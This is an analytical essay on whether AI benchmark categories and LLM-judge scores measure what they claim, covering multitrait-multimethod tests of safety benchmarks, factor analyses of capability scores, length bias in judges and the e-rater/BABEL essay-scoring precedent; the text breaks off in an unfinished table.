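The methods also need to be different for their agreement to show validity. Campbell and Fiske describe reliability as agreement between two very similar methods and validity as agreement between two very different ones, with many degrees in between. Three of the five scorers in Khan and Hadfield-Menell's study use GPT-4o-mini as the judge, so agreement among those three partly reflects GPT-4o-mini's consistency.

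Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, point out that the original requirements use raw correlations, which random error lowers, and include no test of statistical significance. In the schoolchildren study, the word test's reliability for courtesy was only 0.28. Correcting for error in both methods would raise the correlation between the two courtesy scores from 0.13 to about 0.27, but it would also raise the correlation between the courtesy and honesty ratings to about 0.91, so the conclusion still holds.

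### Fraud passes and privacy fails

Khan and Hadfield-Menell applied the third requirement to harm categories, treating the categories as traits and the benchmarks as methods. For each benchmark, they ranked the 13 models by how unsafe their answers to fraud prompts were. The average rank correlation between different benchmarks' fraud rankings was 0.842. The average correlation between a benchmark's fraud ranking and its own rankings for other harms was 0.813. Fraud meets the requirement because the first average is slightly higher.

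Models' privacy rankings had a correlation of only 0.290 between benchmarks, but a correlation of 0.685 with their rankings on other harms in the same benchmark. A model's ranking on a benchmark's other harms therefore predicts its privacy ranking there better than its privacy ranking in a different benchmark does.

| Category | Same category, different benchmarks | Different categories, same benchmark | Difference |
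|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 | +0.029 |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 | +0.006 |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 | +0.006 |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 | +0.003 |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 | −0.026 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 | −0.027 |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 | −0.029 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 | −0.332 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 | −0.387 |
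| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 | −0.395 |

Four of the ten categories pass, all by less than 0.03. Such margins mean little with 13 models, because a single correlation of 0.842 would have a 95% interval of about 0.54 to 0.95 by the usual approximation. Averaging over several pairs of benchmarks removes some noise, but every pair uses the same 13 models. Fraud passes and malware fails by similar margins, and it is hard to see why malware would be a vaguer idea than fraud.

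The table divides more clearly between the first seven categories, where the two correlations are almost equal, and the last three, where they differ by at least 0.33. Chance is less likely to explain gaps that large, although the interval for a single correlation of 0.290 is also wide, from about −0.31 to 0.73.

Correlations from small groups of models have misled researchers before. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared safety benchmarks for AI agents. With seven models, they found a correlation of −0.64 between avoiding harmful tasks and recognising harmless behaviour as harmless, an apparent trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. A quarter of the random groups of seven they drew from the 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5 in size, positive or negative.

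Khan and Hadfield-Menell also matched categories by name. One benchmark might test privacy with requests for a named person's address, and another with questions about how data breaches work. A low correlation could mean that the benchmarks test different behaviour, even if each tests its own kind well. The analysis also combines hate, harassment and violence into a single category, so benchmarks could differ in how much of each they include.

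The paper presents its analysis as exploratory evidence about whether rankings agree, "rather than … a test of whether construct validity holds". Its conclusion, however, states that construct validity "holds for concrete harm categories". The first description is the accurate one. The data give good reason not to treat privacy scores from different benchmarks as interchangeable, but they don't establish that fraud scores measure fraud.

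### A general tendency to comply

Even a correlation of 0.842 between two fraud rankings may have little to do with fraud, because some models refuse most harmful requests and others comply with most of them. This difference would make rankings similar across benchmarks and categories.

A simplified model shows what the test can detect. Suppose the variation between models in each score has four independent parts: a share *g* from the general tendency to comply, a share *c* specific to the category, a share *m* specific to the benchmark, and random error. If the shares are the same for every score, the expected correlations are:

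- same category, different benchmarks: *g* + *c*
- different categories, same benchmark: *g* + *m*
- different categories, different benchmarks: *g*

Khan and Hadfield-Menell compare the first two correlations. Subtracting one from the other cancels the general tendency, *g*, and leaves *c* − *m*. Fraud's margin of 0.029 therefore shows only that the part specific to fraud is slightly larger than the part specific to the benchmark. The published figures are consistent with different values of *g*. If *g* were 0.80, the fraud part would be about 0.04, and the rankings would hardly reflect fraud. If *g* were 0.50, it would be about 0.34, a substantial share. The third correlation, which Campbell and Fiske's second requirement calls for, would distinguish these cases.

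Two pieces of evidence suggest that *g* is large. First, three of the 13 models had their refusals removed, so they would tend to rank as unsafe in every category. Second, in a larger study, *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 61 model configurations on prompts covering 18 types of harm in ten languages. They used factor analysis, which looks for underlying patterns that could explain why scores rise and fall together. The strongest pattern was 7.37 times as large as the next, well above their threshold of 3 for treating safety as a single dimension. They concluded that models refuse different harms mainly through a shared mechanism.

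On a second dataset, though, the ratio was only 3.31, which Zhang and colleagues call borderline. Many of the 61 configurations were also the same model at different settings, so there were far fewer distinct models. One LLM judge, GPT-5.2, graded all the answers used in the main analysis. If it consistently graded a certain style of answer strictly, models' scores would also rise and fall together across harms. A general tendency to comply is likely, but the judge could have produced part of the pattern.

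Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, found direct evidence that scoring format affects which benchmarks agree. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. For benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, they tested whether a shared subject or a shared scoring format did more to make two benchmarks rank models alike. With three formats (multiple choice, exact matching and LLM judging), the effect of a shared format was about twice that of a shared subject, 0.275 against 0.138. When they grouped the formats into LLM judging and everything else, the effect of format rose to 0.526 and a shared subject no longer made rankings more alike.

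Likewise, rankings for race and gender bias within one benchmark were more alike than rankings for gender bias from two different benchmarks. The schoolchildren's ratings showed the same pattern, but there the ratings came from classmates rather than benchmarks.

Some categories separate well. Desai and colleagues found that models scoring higher on refusing harmful requests tended to score lower on tests of over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. This pattern is expected, because benchmark designers created over-refusal tests to catch models that are too cautious. Other safety scores may partly reflect general ability, a problem that also affects capability categories.

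Desai and colleagues also warn that weak correlations don't prove benchmarks are bad, because some concepts combine parts that need not go together. Their example is the Apgar score for newborn babies, which adds up five signs. Privacy might be similar. A model that never leaks personal data could still help a stalker, so benchmarks for leaks and stalking could both be sound even if their scores correlate weakly. Neither score should then be used in place of the other, and a report that a model is "good on privacy" should specify which behaviour the benchmark tested.

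Tests labelled "safety" can also measure different things. In Wang and colleagues' study, Llama-3.1-8B scored best of 18 models at not carrying out harmful tasks but worst at recognising harmless agent behaviour, correctly clearing only 4% of harmless records. Two tests of compliance with harmful requests agreed much better, with a correlation of 0.72 across 19 models after an adjustment for general knowledge, although the interval was wide, from 0.17 to 0.97. Wang and colleagues treat this as evidence that the two tests measure something similar, not that either measures safety in general.

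A stronger version of Khan and Hadfield-Menell's test would match prompts by the requests they contain instead of by category name, report the correlations between different categories in different benchmarks, and use more models. Marsh and colleagues offer a version of Campbell and Fiske's method that corrects for measurement error and tests each requirement statistically, but they demonstrate it on data from 18,047 people. Benchmark researchers usually have a few dozen models, many of them closely related, so small differences between correlations will remain hard to interpret.

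## Do human categories of ability fit the scores of AI models?

Capability tests also use human-defined categories, such as reasoning, reading comprehension or scientific knowledge. One check on these categories is whether a program sorts test questions into them as people would. Another is whether models that do well on one reasoning test also tend to do well on other reasoning tests. A category can pass either check and fail the other. For example, teachers could agree perfectly on which exam questions mention animals, and a program could pick out the same ones, but pupils don't have a separate ability to answer questions about animals.

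### Rating what a question demands

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, wrote 18 rubrics for rating a question's demands, each from 0 (none) to 5 or above. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual the question is and how much work it involves, which make it harder without requiring more ability. For example, ten easy sums marked as a single question are harder to get right than one sum, but need no more skill with numbers. A nineteenth rating records how hard the answer is to guess.

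GPT-4o applied the 18 rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, rating the questions themselves rather than any model's answers. To check its ratings, five of the paper's authors rated 50 questions on each rubric, with three people rating each question independently. When their ratings differed by two levels or more, they met and discussed the question until they reached a consensus. They settled the rest by majority vote.

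The researchers measured agreement with an index called *r*<sub>WG</sub>, which organisational psychologists use for groups of raters. For a single item, its standard formula is

*r*<sub>WG</sub> = 1 − *s*² / σ²

Here *s*² is the variance of the item's ratings, and σ² is the variance expected if raters picked levels at random, with every level equally likely. For *A* levels, σ² is (*A*² − 1) / 12, which is about 2.92 for the six levels here. With two raters, the index is 1 if they choose the same level, 0.83 if they are one level apart (*s*² = 0.5), and 0.31 if they are two levels apart. Researchers then average the index over items.

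Unlike ordinary kappa, *r*<sub>WG</sub> penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Kappa's baseline for chance is based on how often the raters used each label, while the baseline for this version of *r*<sub>WG</sub> is always imaginary raters who use all six levels equally. *r*<sub>WG</sub> is therefore high whenever the ratings fall in a narrow range. For example, if the human consensus put a third of the questions at level 2, a third at level 3 and a third at level 4, a program that answered 3 every time would have a kappa of zero and an *r*<sub>WG</sub> of 0.89.

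Zhou and colleagues reduced this risk, but did not eliminate it, by including at least three questions at each level. If the other 32 questions on a rubric were all at level 3, the program that always answered 3 would still score about 0.80.

Before their meeting, the human raters agreed with one another at 0.70 to 0.91, depending on the rubric, averaging 0.83. GPT-4o agreed with their consensus at 0.75 to 0.94, averaging 0.86. With the usual sample variance, 0.86 corresponds to a typical gap of a little under one level. A consensus is easier to match than an individual, so GPT-4o's higher figure doesn't mean it is a better rater than the people. Zhou and colleagues called the 0.86 a Spearman correlation in one passage of the paper's first version, circulated in March 2025, but they give it as *r*<sub>WG</sub> throughout the published version.

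This is reasonable evidence that GPT-4o reads the rubrics much as the authors do, but weaker evidence about experts in general. The raters belonged to the team that wrote the rubrics, and they reported that some questions were beyond their knowledge. They also could not explain a few of their ratings afterwards, and suspected tiredness.

### How well the ratings predict success

In the March 2025 version, Zhou and colleagues say that the levels have no correct values to check against and that human raters are not a gold standard. For further support, they trained a simple program for each of 15 language models to predict, from a question's 19 ratings alone, whether the model would answer it correctly.

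They scored the predictions with AUROC, the probability that the program rated the model as more likely to succeed on a question it got right than on one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5. The averages below come from the paper and its supplement, and give more weight to more accurate models.

| Ratings used | New questions from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
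| All except unusualness, amount of work and guessability | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| The six most informative | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Only unusualness, amount of work and guessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

A language model trained on the full text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks (0.84) but fell to 0.79 on new ones. The ratings therefore capture something about difficulty that carries over to new tasks, which agreement with five people could not have shown.

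The results are weaker evidence on whether the 18 categories are separate abilities. Six ratings predict success almost as well as all 19, and three ratings that describe no ability achieve more than half of the full set's improvement over guessing. A program could predict well even if the ratings mostly reflected one general level of difficulty. Still, the choice of categories seems to matter somewhat. Zhou and colleagues also tried a fixed formula that compares a model's ability on each scale with the question's demand. Its AUROC averaged 0.76 with their own scales and 0.67 with an existing six-category taxonomy of tasks.

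The ratings can also help explain why benchmarks with the same label give different results. Zhou and colleagues define a model's ability on a scale as the level at which it answers half the questions correctly. A 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen, trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, has an ability of 4.2 to 4.5 on three kinds of reasoning. It scored 90.5% on GSM8K, where school maths problems typically demand levels 0 to 2 of each kind, and 13.3% on the hard part of OlymMATH, where demands are around 4 and sometimes 5. The model did slightly worse on GPQA, a science benchmark, than on the easy part of OlymMATH because GPQA demands less reasoning but also requires a lot of scientific knowledge.

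The researchers checked whether each of the 20 benchmarks measures what its designers say it does. A benchmark had to place a wide range of demands on the abilities it is meant to test (an average of at least 2 and a standard deviation of at least 1) and low demands on everything else (an average below 2). None met both conditions. MedCalcBench, which is meant to test medical calculation, varied enough only in how much searching through text it required. The researchers chose these cut-offs themselves, and a benchmark of hard logic puzzles at a constant level 4 would fail the first condition even though it tests logic. But the finding that most benchmarks mix several demands doesn't depend on the exact cut-offs.

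The same mixing affects the ability estimates. To estimate logical ability at level 4, the researchers use questions whose other demands are no higher than 4. Some of these questions may also require level-4 knowledge, so a model that fails them may lack knowledge rather than logical ability.

### Naming categories found inside a model

Researchers can also let a program find categories first and then ask whether people recognise them. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, which studies "thinking" models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They recorded a model's internal activity during each sentence of its reasoning and trained a small network, called a sparse autoencoder, to describe that activity with a limited set of features. They tried sets of 5 to 50 features, with each feature serving as a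 category of reasoning step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal.

A language model then read the 100 sentences that activated each category most strongly, plus 100 random sentences from that category, and gave the category a name. For one model, 14 of the 15 names matched a human-written label. The categories were also fairly stable. When the researchers retrained the network five times from different random starting points, an average of 93% of the features reappeared.

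Matching names show that people and a language model interpret a set of sentences the same way, but not that the category affects how well a model reasons. Venhoff and colleagues tested for that effect by nudging the internal activity of the base model, which had no reasoning training, towards a particular category at the points where the thinking model would have used it. In two pairs of models, this closed about 77% of the gap in maths accuracy between the base model and the thinking model. Choosing the category at random closed only 20% to 28% of the gap.

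This is much stronger evidence for the categories than their names are, and the experiment would have come out the same if the language model had called "checking a result" something else. However, well-formed categories did not guarantee success. In models that had learned to reason by imitating another model, the nudges closed an average of only 11% of the gap, although the categories scored about as well on the researchers' measures of clarity and distinctness. Venhoff and colleagues think imitation teaches such models ways of reasoning that the base model lacks, but they accept that their nudging method may work less well there.

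### What factor analysis does

Psychologists have long used factor analysis to study whether people's scores within a category rise and fall together, and the same question applies to AI models. Researchers use the method, which Zhang and colleagues applied to refusals, to look for a small number of hidden quantities, called factors, that could explain the correlations between tests.

In a hypothetical example, many models of the same size take two maths benchmarks and two reading benchmarks. Each score has a variance of 1, of which 0.8 comes from the model's ability in that subject and 0.2 is noise. Maths and reading ability are unrelated. The two maths benchmarks then correlate at 0.8, as do the two reading benchmarks, while a maths and a reading benchmark correlate at zero, a pattern that two factors explain.

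If the example also includes models of very different sizes, the larger models do better at everything, which adds 4 to the variance of every score. Two benchmarks in the same subject then correlate at (4 + 0.8) / 5, or 0.96, and two in different subjects at 4 / 5, or 0.80.

| | Models of one size | Models of many sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation within a subject | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Correlation between subjects | 0 | 0.80 |
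| Variation along the first factor | 1.8 benchmarks' worth (45%) | 3.56 benchmarks' worth (89%) |
| Variation along the second factor | 1.8 benchmarks' worth (45%) | 0.36 benchmarks' worth (9%) |

Kaiser's rule, which is common, keeps only factors that account for more variation than a single benchmark does. It gives two factors for the first group of models and one for the second. Maths and reading ability are just as separate in the second group as in the first, but differences in model size hide the separation.

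Researchers name the factors themselves, based on the loadings, which measure how strongly each benchmark depends on each factor. They also have to choose between sets of factors that fit equally well. In the first group of models, "maths" and "reading" explain the correlations perfectly, but so do "overall level" and "better at maths than at reading". Researchers usually prefer the version in which each benchmark depends mainly on one factor, which makes the factors easier to name but doesn't improve the fit.

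### From one factor to eight

The early studies of language models found different numbers of factors. According to the supplement by Zhou and colleagues, Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling (predicting text). These partly matched a classification they had made beforehand. Ilić and Gignac (2024) found only one, a general factor. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the different sets of models. That would fit the example above, but a different choice of benchmarks could have the same effect.

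*Can the capability of Large Language Models be described by human ability?* (Zan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct comparison with human categories. The researchers collected results for over 80 models on 37 benchmarks and sorted the benchmarks into six human abilities and 11 narrower ones. They then grouped the benchmarks by how similarly the benchmarks rank models. The distance between two benchmarks was √(2(1 − *r*<sub>s</sub>)), where *r*<sub>s</sub> is their Spearman rank correlation, so benchmarks with identical rankings are at distance 0 and unrelated ones at about 1.41. To keep model size from dominating, their main analysis used only the 52 models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

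Some human categories fit the models' scores well. All six exam benchmarks fell into one group, and the two maths benchmarks, MATH and GSM8K, had a correlation of 0.855. The summarisation and common-sense categories fit poorly. The three summarisation benchmarks fell into three different groups. Among the common-sense benchmarks, SIQA, which asks about social situations, had a correlation of only 0.20 with HellaSwag and 0.058 with PIQA.

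If scores are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.855 between MATH and GSM8K means that when two models are chosen at random, the one that scores higher on MATH will also score higher on GSM8K about 83% of the time. For SIQA and PIQA, the figure is about 52%, barely above chance. The sample of 52 models leaves some uncertainty, but the true correlation between SIQA and PIQA is unlikely to be much above 0.33.

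Zan and colleagues conclude that summarisation may not be a single capability of these models, but noisy scoring would also produce low correlations. Summaries are hard to score automatically, and a common method counts the words that a summary shares with a reference summary. Without knowing how reliable each benchmark is, we can't tell whether a category lacks a common ability or has poor tests.

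High correlations within a category also have other possible explanations. Most of the exam benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, and Desai and colleagues found that a shared scoring format makes benchmarks rank models alike. Within three of the exam benchmarks, rankings on separate subjects such as science and the humanities were also very close to the overall ranking. This suggests that the exam benchmarks reflect a general ability to take exams more than knowledge of particular subjects, although the rankings would be somewhat similar anyway because each subject is part of the total. A multitrait-multimethod test across different scoring formats would help separate these explanations.

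Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, began with the scores instead of human categories. They ran 60 models on 44 tasks and used a form of factor analysis that covers only the variation shared between tasks. They kept eight factors, based on Kaiser's rule and a requirement that the factors explain 85% of the variation. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 then named the factors from summaries of the tasks with the highest loadings. The names include "general language understanding", "long-document comprehension", "precision and fidelity" and "graduate-level reasoning".

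Many tasks that look alike fell into different groups. GPQA and TriviaQA both consist of factual questions, but GPQA fell under graduate-level reasoning and TriviaQA under long-document comprehension. Other tasks fell into the same group even though they look unrelated. The precision and fidelity group, for example, includes both a maths test and a summarisation test. Maimon and colleagues explain that both require exactness.

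One factor is called "entailment and bias", where entailment means working out whether one sentence follows from another. But two of the tasks that test entailment, MNLI and Contract-NLI, fell under general language understanding instead. Maimon and colleagues suggest that the entailment task in the first factor needs finer reasoning than MNLI does, and that Contract-NLI is relatively easy. That may be right, but explanations like this are easy to produce after the fact, and someone who knew only the factor's name would have expected it to include all three tasks. The researchers found that different language models gave the factors consistent names, which shows that the names suit the lists of tasks, but not that the factors are the abilities the names describe.

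The number eight is also uncertain. The method treats the factors as uncorrelated, whereas most human abilities are correlated, so the separateness of the eight skills is partly an assumption. The researchers also estimated the 946 pairwise correlations among the 44 tasks from 60 models belonging to only 24 families. Maimon and colleagues do not claim that eight is the one correct number, and they use the factors mainly for practical purposes, such as identifying redundant benchmarks, for which the factors' names matter less.

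### Separating ability from size

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that both psychologists and computer scientists have handled model size badly. Psychologists' ordinary factor analysis leaves size out, so the main factor is often a stand-in for the number of parameters. Computer scientists' scaling laws predict performance from size but assume that benchmark scores contain no measurement error.

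Kearns combines the two approaches in what he calls the structured capabilities model. In it, an AI model's size influences its capabilities, which influence its benchmark scores, with some error. He fitted this and the two older kinds of model to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public table of scores for open models. The combined model fitted the scores better than ordinary factor analysis, after allowing for its complexity, and no longer produced one dominant factor that tracked size. It also predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the fitting more accurately than the scaling-law approach did.

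In the invented example, removing the effect of size would bring the correlation of 0.96 back to 0.80 and the correlation of 0.80 back to zero, and the maths and reading factors would reappear. In real data, however, the number of parameters is only one of the things that make a model generally better. Two models of the same size can differ greatly in the amount and quality of their training text, and those differences could produce a general factor of their own.

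A dominant factor that follows model size can still reflect real ability. Among children aged five to fifteen, scores on vocabulary and arithmetic tests rise together because older children are better at both. The common factor is mostly age, but the older children really can do more arithmetic. Likewise, a large model may owe its high maths score to its size and still be good at maths. The factor becomes a problem when someone treats it as evidence of a specific ability, such as reasoning, that the data can't distinguish from general improvement.

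### How training and the choice of models shape the factors

Training can create a factor by making unrelated skills correlate across models. Suppose arithmetic and proof-writing are unrelated, each with a standard deviation of 1 point, and half of all developers train on a collection of maths texts that raises both scores by 2 points. Across all the models, the two skills now correlate at 0.5. A factor analysis would detect a "maths ability", but it would come from the developers' choice of data. If every developer used the collection, the correlation would disappear, even though every model would have become better at maths.

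Leaked test questions can make a sound category look incoherent, because a model trained on one benchmark's answers will do well on that benchmark but no better on others in the same category. Closely related models can make scores in different categories appear linked, for example when the sample includes ten variants of one model that happens to be good at coding and poor at law.

Categories of ability can also become visible as models change. Until 2024, most models answered without working through a problem first, and Zhou and colleagues point out that their reasoning scales might have distinguished few of them. The scales became much more informative once developers began training models to reason at length. In their results, models' knowledge depended mainly on size, while training to reason improved logic, maths and, more surprisingly, understanding of other people's minds. These different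 effects are some evidence that knowledge and reasoning are distinct in these models.

The factor studies provide little evidence about current leading models. Zan and colleagues' main analysis covers models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and they report that the groups changed in models with 10 to 20 billion. The open models in Maimon and colleagues' study have at most 27 billion parameters.

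### Can a category be useful if scores don't cluster by it?

Defenders of human categories can reply that the categories are meant to describe abilities people care about, not the inner structure of AI models. A hospital wants to know how well a model summarises patient records, and a regulator may need to know how much it can do in chemistry, whether or not the relevant scores form a factor. Categories that people understand also stay the same when new models arrive, while factors can change within months. Zhou and colleagues similarly count two abilities as distinct if many conceivable tasks need a lot of one and little of the other, even if the two go together in every existing model. They could therefore include reasoning before reasoning scores distinguished many models.

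This reply is a convincing reason to keep a category, but it doesn't explain how to interpret the category's score. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that treating a score as evidence of capability already assumes a theory of what capability is, and that evaluators seldom state theirs. Most average the results, which treats every question as equally informative. Other theories from educational testing lead to different interpretations of the same answers. For example, 3 + 4 − 1 requires both addition and subtraction, so a pupil who can only add will get it wrong. If every question in a test were like this, a pupil who had mastered one of the two skills could still score near zero.

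If the benchmarks in a category rank models similarly, it matters little which one is used, and their average is easy to defend as a measure of something they share. Otherwise, the average summarizes a particular list of tasks, and the evaluator has to justify that list. For example, if a regulator required a minimum score for "common sense", a model might pass on SIQA and fail on PIQA, and neither result would be more correct.

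A score could be justified by showing that its tasks match the work a model will do, in the right proportions, or that it predicts how well the model does that work. A hospital could defend a summarisation score based on a random sample of its own records, even if that score had no relation to performance on news articles. Expert agreement that three public benchmarks all involve summarising would not be enough to justify the hospital choosing a model by its average on them. When scores within a category diverge, publishing them separately lets users look at the task closest to their own.

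## How can a scorer agree with experts and still measure something else?

A scorer can match experts without detecting the property they are judging, if it responds to something that usually accompanies that property. Suppose experts score a set of answers for quality, and their scores have a correlation of 0.9 with the answers' true quality. Better answers also tend to be longer, so length has a correlation of 0.7 with quality. The experts don't reward length itself, which means that length is related to their scores only through quality. Two programs score the same answers:

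- A word counter scores each answer by its length alone.
- A noisy reader responds only to quality but makes many random errors, so its scores have a correlation of 0.7 with quality.

When two measures are related only through a third, and the relationships are roughly linear, their correlation is the product of their correlations with the third. Each program's scores therefore correlate at 0.7 × 0.9, or 0.63, with the experts' scores. A researcher who looked only at this figure would think the programs were equally good.

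They separate once we compare answers of the same length. The word counter gives all of these the same score, while the noisy reader still tends to give the better ones higher scores. A partial correlation estimates how closely a scorer *S* and the experts *E* agree among answers of the same length *L*:

*r*<sub>SE·L</sub> = (*r*<sub>SE</sub> − *r*<sub>SL</sub> *r*<sub>EL</sub>) / √((1 − *r*<sub>SL</sub>²)(1 − *r*<sub>EL</sub>²))

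For the noisy reader, *r*<sub>SE</sub> and *r*<sub>EL</sub> are both 0.63, and *r*<sub>SL</sub> is 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. The partial correlation is 0.47.

| Correlation of the program's scores | Word counter | Noisy reader |
|---|---|---|
| With the experts' scores | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| With length | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| With the experts' scores, among answers of the same length | None | 0.47 |

The difference matters when length no longer predicts quality. If a developer trains a chatbot to write longer answers that are no better, the word counter's scores will rise but the noisy reader's will not.

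The noisy reader never uses length, yet its correlation fell from 0.63 to 0.47, so a fall like this doesn't prove that a scorer rewards length. Comparing only answers of equal length also discards real differences in quality if longer answers are better because they cover more of the question.

Real scorers are more likely to respond to both quality and length. Kishore (2026) simulated such a case in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, using invented scores from 0 to 5 for 120 short requests written by learners of English. Each request had scores from three simulated human raters and three simulated language models, and Kishore added a length bonus only to the models' scores. The models' average correlated at 0.88 with the human average, and the two were at almost the same level. The models' average also agreed with the human raters at least as closely as the human raters agreed with one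 another.

None of these checks revealed the bonus. Kishore found it by testing whether the gap between the models' scores and the human scores grew with length. Requests averaged 31 words, and for every extra 9.5 words, the models' scores rose by 0.23 points relative to the human scores. The bonus also made the models look more reliable, because all three rewarded length in the same way. Kishore chose the size of the bias, so the simulation can't show how common such biases are, but it does show that a scorer can have one and still pass every usual check. The test that found the bias needs no new labels, but someone has to think of testing for length.

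### The precedent of automated essay scoring

Testing companies faced this problem long before LLM judges existed. In 1966 Ellis Page, who first developed automated essay scoring, coined the terms "trin" and "prox" to describe it. A trin is the intrinsic quality a tester cares about, such as good word choice. A prox is something a computer can count to approximate that quality, such as the share of words not on a list of common words.

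Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE, a graduate school admissions test, built a program called e-rater on the same principle. E-rater measures features such as grammar errors, sentence variety and vocabulary, and combines them in an equation fitted to predict human scores. Burstein and Chodorow reported in *Automated Essay Scoring for Nonnative English Speakers* (1999) that human readers agreed with one another about 92% of the time, and with e-rater about as often. According to the argument from human parity, e-rater could therefore replace a human reader.

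Essay testers traditionally counted two scores as agreeing if they were identical or, under a looser rule, if they were within a point of each other. The looser rule is easy to satisfy. Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, used 1,000 essays by US school students that human raters had scored from 1 to 6. A program that gave every essay a 3 would be within a point of the human score for 85% of them. *Computer Reader Agreement for the GRE Writing Assessment*, an ETS paper from 2000, examined how often readers of about 1,500 test-takers' essays would agree by chance, and recommended reporting Cohen's kappa as well.

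ETS also looked for ways e-rater might fail if it were the only scorer in an important exam (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2001, *Stumping E-Rater*). According to *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018), the researchers asked experts in writing and language technology to write essays that would earn a higher or lower score than they deserved. The experts found it easier to get a score that was too high than one that was too low, and repeating the same paragraphs was enough to get an undeservedly high score. ETS then changed the program, and later versions flag repetitive essays and send them to human raters (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2014, *Stumping e-rater*).

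The best-known challenge came from Les Perelman, who had directed writing programmes at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In 2014 he and three students built BABEL, a program that turns one to three keywords into an essay of grammatical-looking nonsense full of long, rare words. One of its essays about holidays includes the question "Why is holiday so boisterous to gluttony?"

*The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) reports the scores of 38 such essays submitted to ETS's practice website for the GRE. None scored below 4 on the six-point scale, and 16 received the top score. Fourteen of those 16 were between 950 and 999 words long, close to the site's limit of 1,000. This suggests that length raised the scores, although the evidence would be weaker if most of the 38 essays were that long. Perelman's web page *BABEL Generator* also lists an essay that received a zero, with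 a notice that it was too long to score accurately.

A program that matched human readers could still make such mistakes because of the essays it had learned from. Students who use rare words and write several full paragraphs usually write well, so the equation gave credit for both. Hardly any students write meaningless essays with a rich vocabulary, so comparing scores on ordinary essays would rarely reveal that e-rater and human readers disagree about such essays. Perelman compares the features to a house full of books, whose owner is probably well read but may have bought the books by the foot. Barkaoui and Woodworth cite a study of Criterion, a classroom program based on e-rater, in which an essay's content accounted for only 1% to 6% of the variation in scores.

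Cahill and colleagues, two of them ETS researchers, confirmed the problem on a much larger scale. They generated 106,239 BABEL essays, and the 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5. The 2016 version gave many of them lower scores, but still higher than they deserved. The researchers then trained a detector on e-rater's own features. It separated BABEL essays from genuine ones without error in a test on 41,260 essays. It also flagged 90 of 434,656 essays from real exams across all five writing tasks (the 76 in the paper's abstract covers one task). Human readers had given 89 of those 90 a score of 1 or less or marked them unscorable.

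The features that earned BABEL essays high marks could also perfectly distinguish them from genuine essays. On e-rater's measure of vocabulary, the two groups did not overlap. The scoring equation added up the credit for each feature and ignored how unusual its value was.

ETS also replied that students are unlikely to write like BABEL in an exam, and that on its most important tests a human also reads each essay, with another reader brought in if the human and machine scores differ widely. Perelman agrees that students could not use BABEL in an exam, and for that reason calls the detector a solution to a problem that doesn't exist. He worries that students can learn BABEL's tricks, such as padding their essays and memorising long words, and that the detector would not catch them.

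The evidence is mixed. In an ETS experiment that Cahill and colleagues describe, researchers replaced up to 5% of the words in real GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, and 80% to 90% of the scores stayed the same. Perelman objects that 5% is only ten words in a 200-word essay. He also quotes another ETS study, in which e-rater scored GRE essays from mainland China, on average, more than half a point higher than human readers did. The ETS researchers suggested that one cause might be coaching schools, which have students memorise long, well-written passages that are partly off topic. Whatever the cause, the gap appeared in essays by real test-takers, and a high overall agreement figure would not have revealed it.

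Human readers mostly agreed with e-rater's scores on ordinary essays, so BABEL doesn't prove that e-rater misjudged them. E-rater is also a far simpler program than an LLM judge, which would probably recognise BABEL's essays as nonsense. Still, the precedent raises a useful question about any scorer's agreement figure: how high could a program score on the same check without understanding the texts?

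### How well can a program do without reading the content?

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, turn that question into a measure of the reference labels, which they call validation power:

validation power = *a*<sub>hum</sub> − *a*<sub>imp</sub>

Here *a*<sub>hum</sub> is the human ceiling, and *a*<sub>imp</sub> is the best agreement achieved by any of a fixed group of deliberately limited programs. One program uses only an answer's length. Another uses surface features such as punctuation, formatting, short strings of characters and the number of hedging words. A third uses signs of how the answer was produced, such as which model wrote it.

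Suppose fraud specialists agree with one another on 90% of answers, and a program that sees only length and formatting matches them on 85%. Validation power is then five percentage points. An LLM judge that matches the specialists on 86% has done hardly better than a program that knows nothing about fraud. If the limited program had managed only 55%, the same 86% would be good evidence that the judge responds to something in the content. (Chen and colleagues correct both terms for chance, which these percentages leave out.)

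They then trained such programs on public label sets that researchers use to check judges, and tested them on labels held back from training. In four of the sets, each item is a pair of answers with a label for the better one, so guessing would match 50% of the labels. A program that saw only surface features matched 55% to 67%.

| Label set | Pairs | Labels matched | Kappa, from pairs | Kappa, from single answers |
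|---|---|---|---|---|
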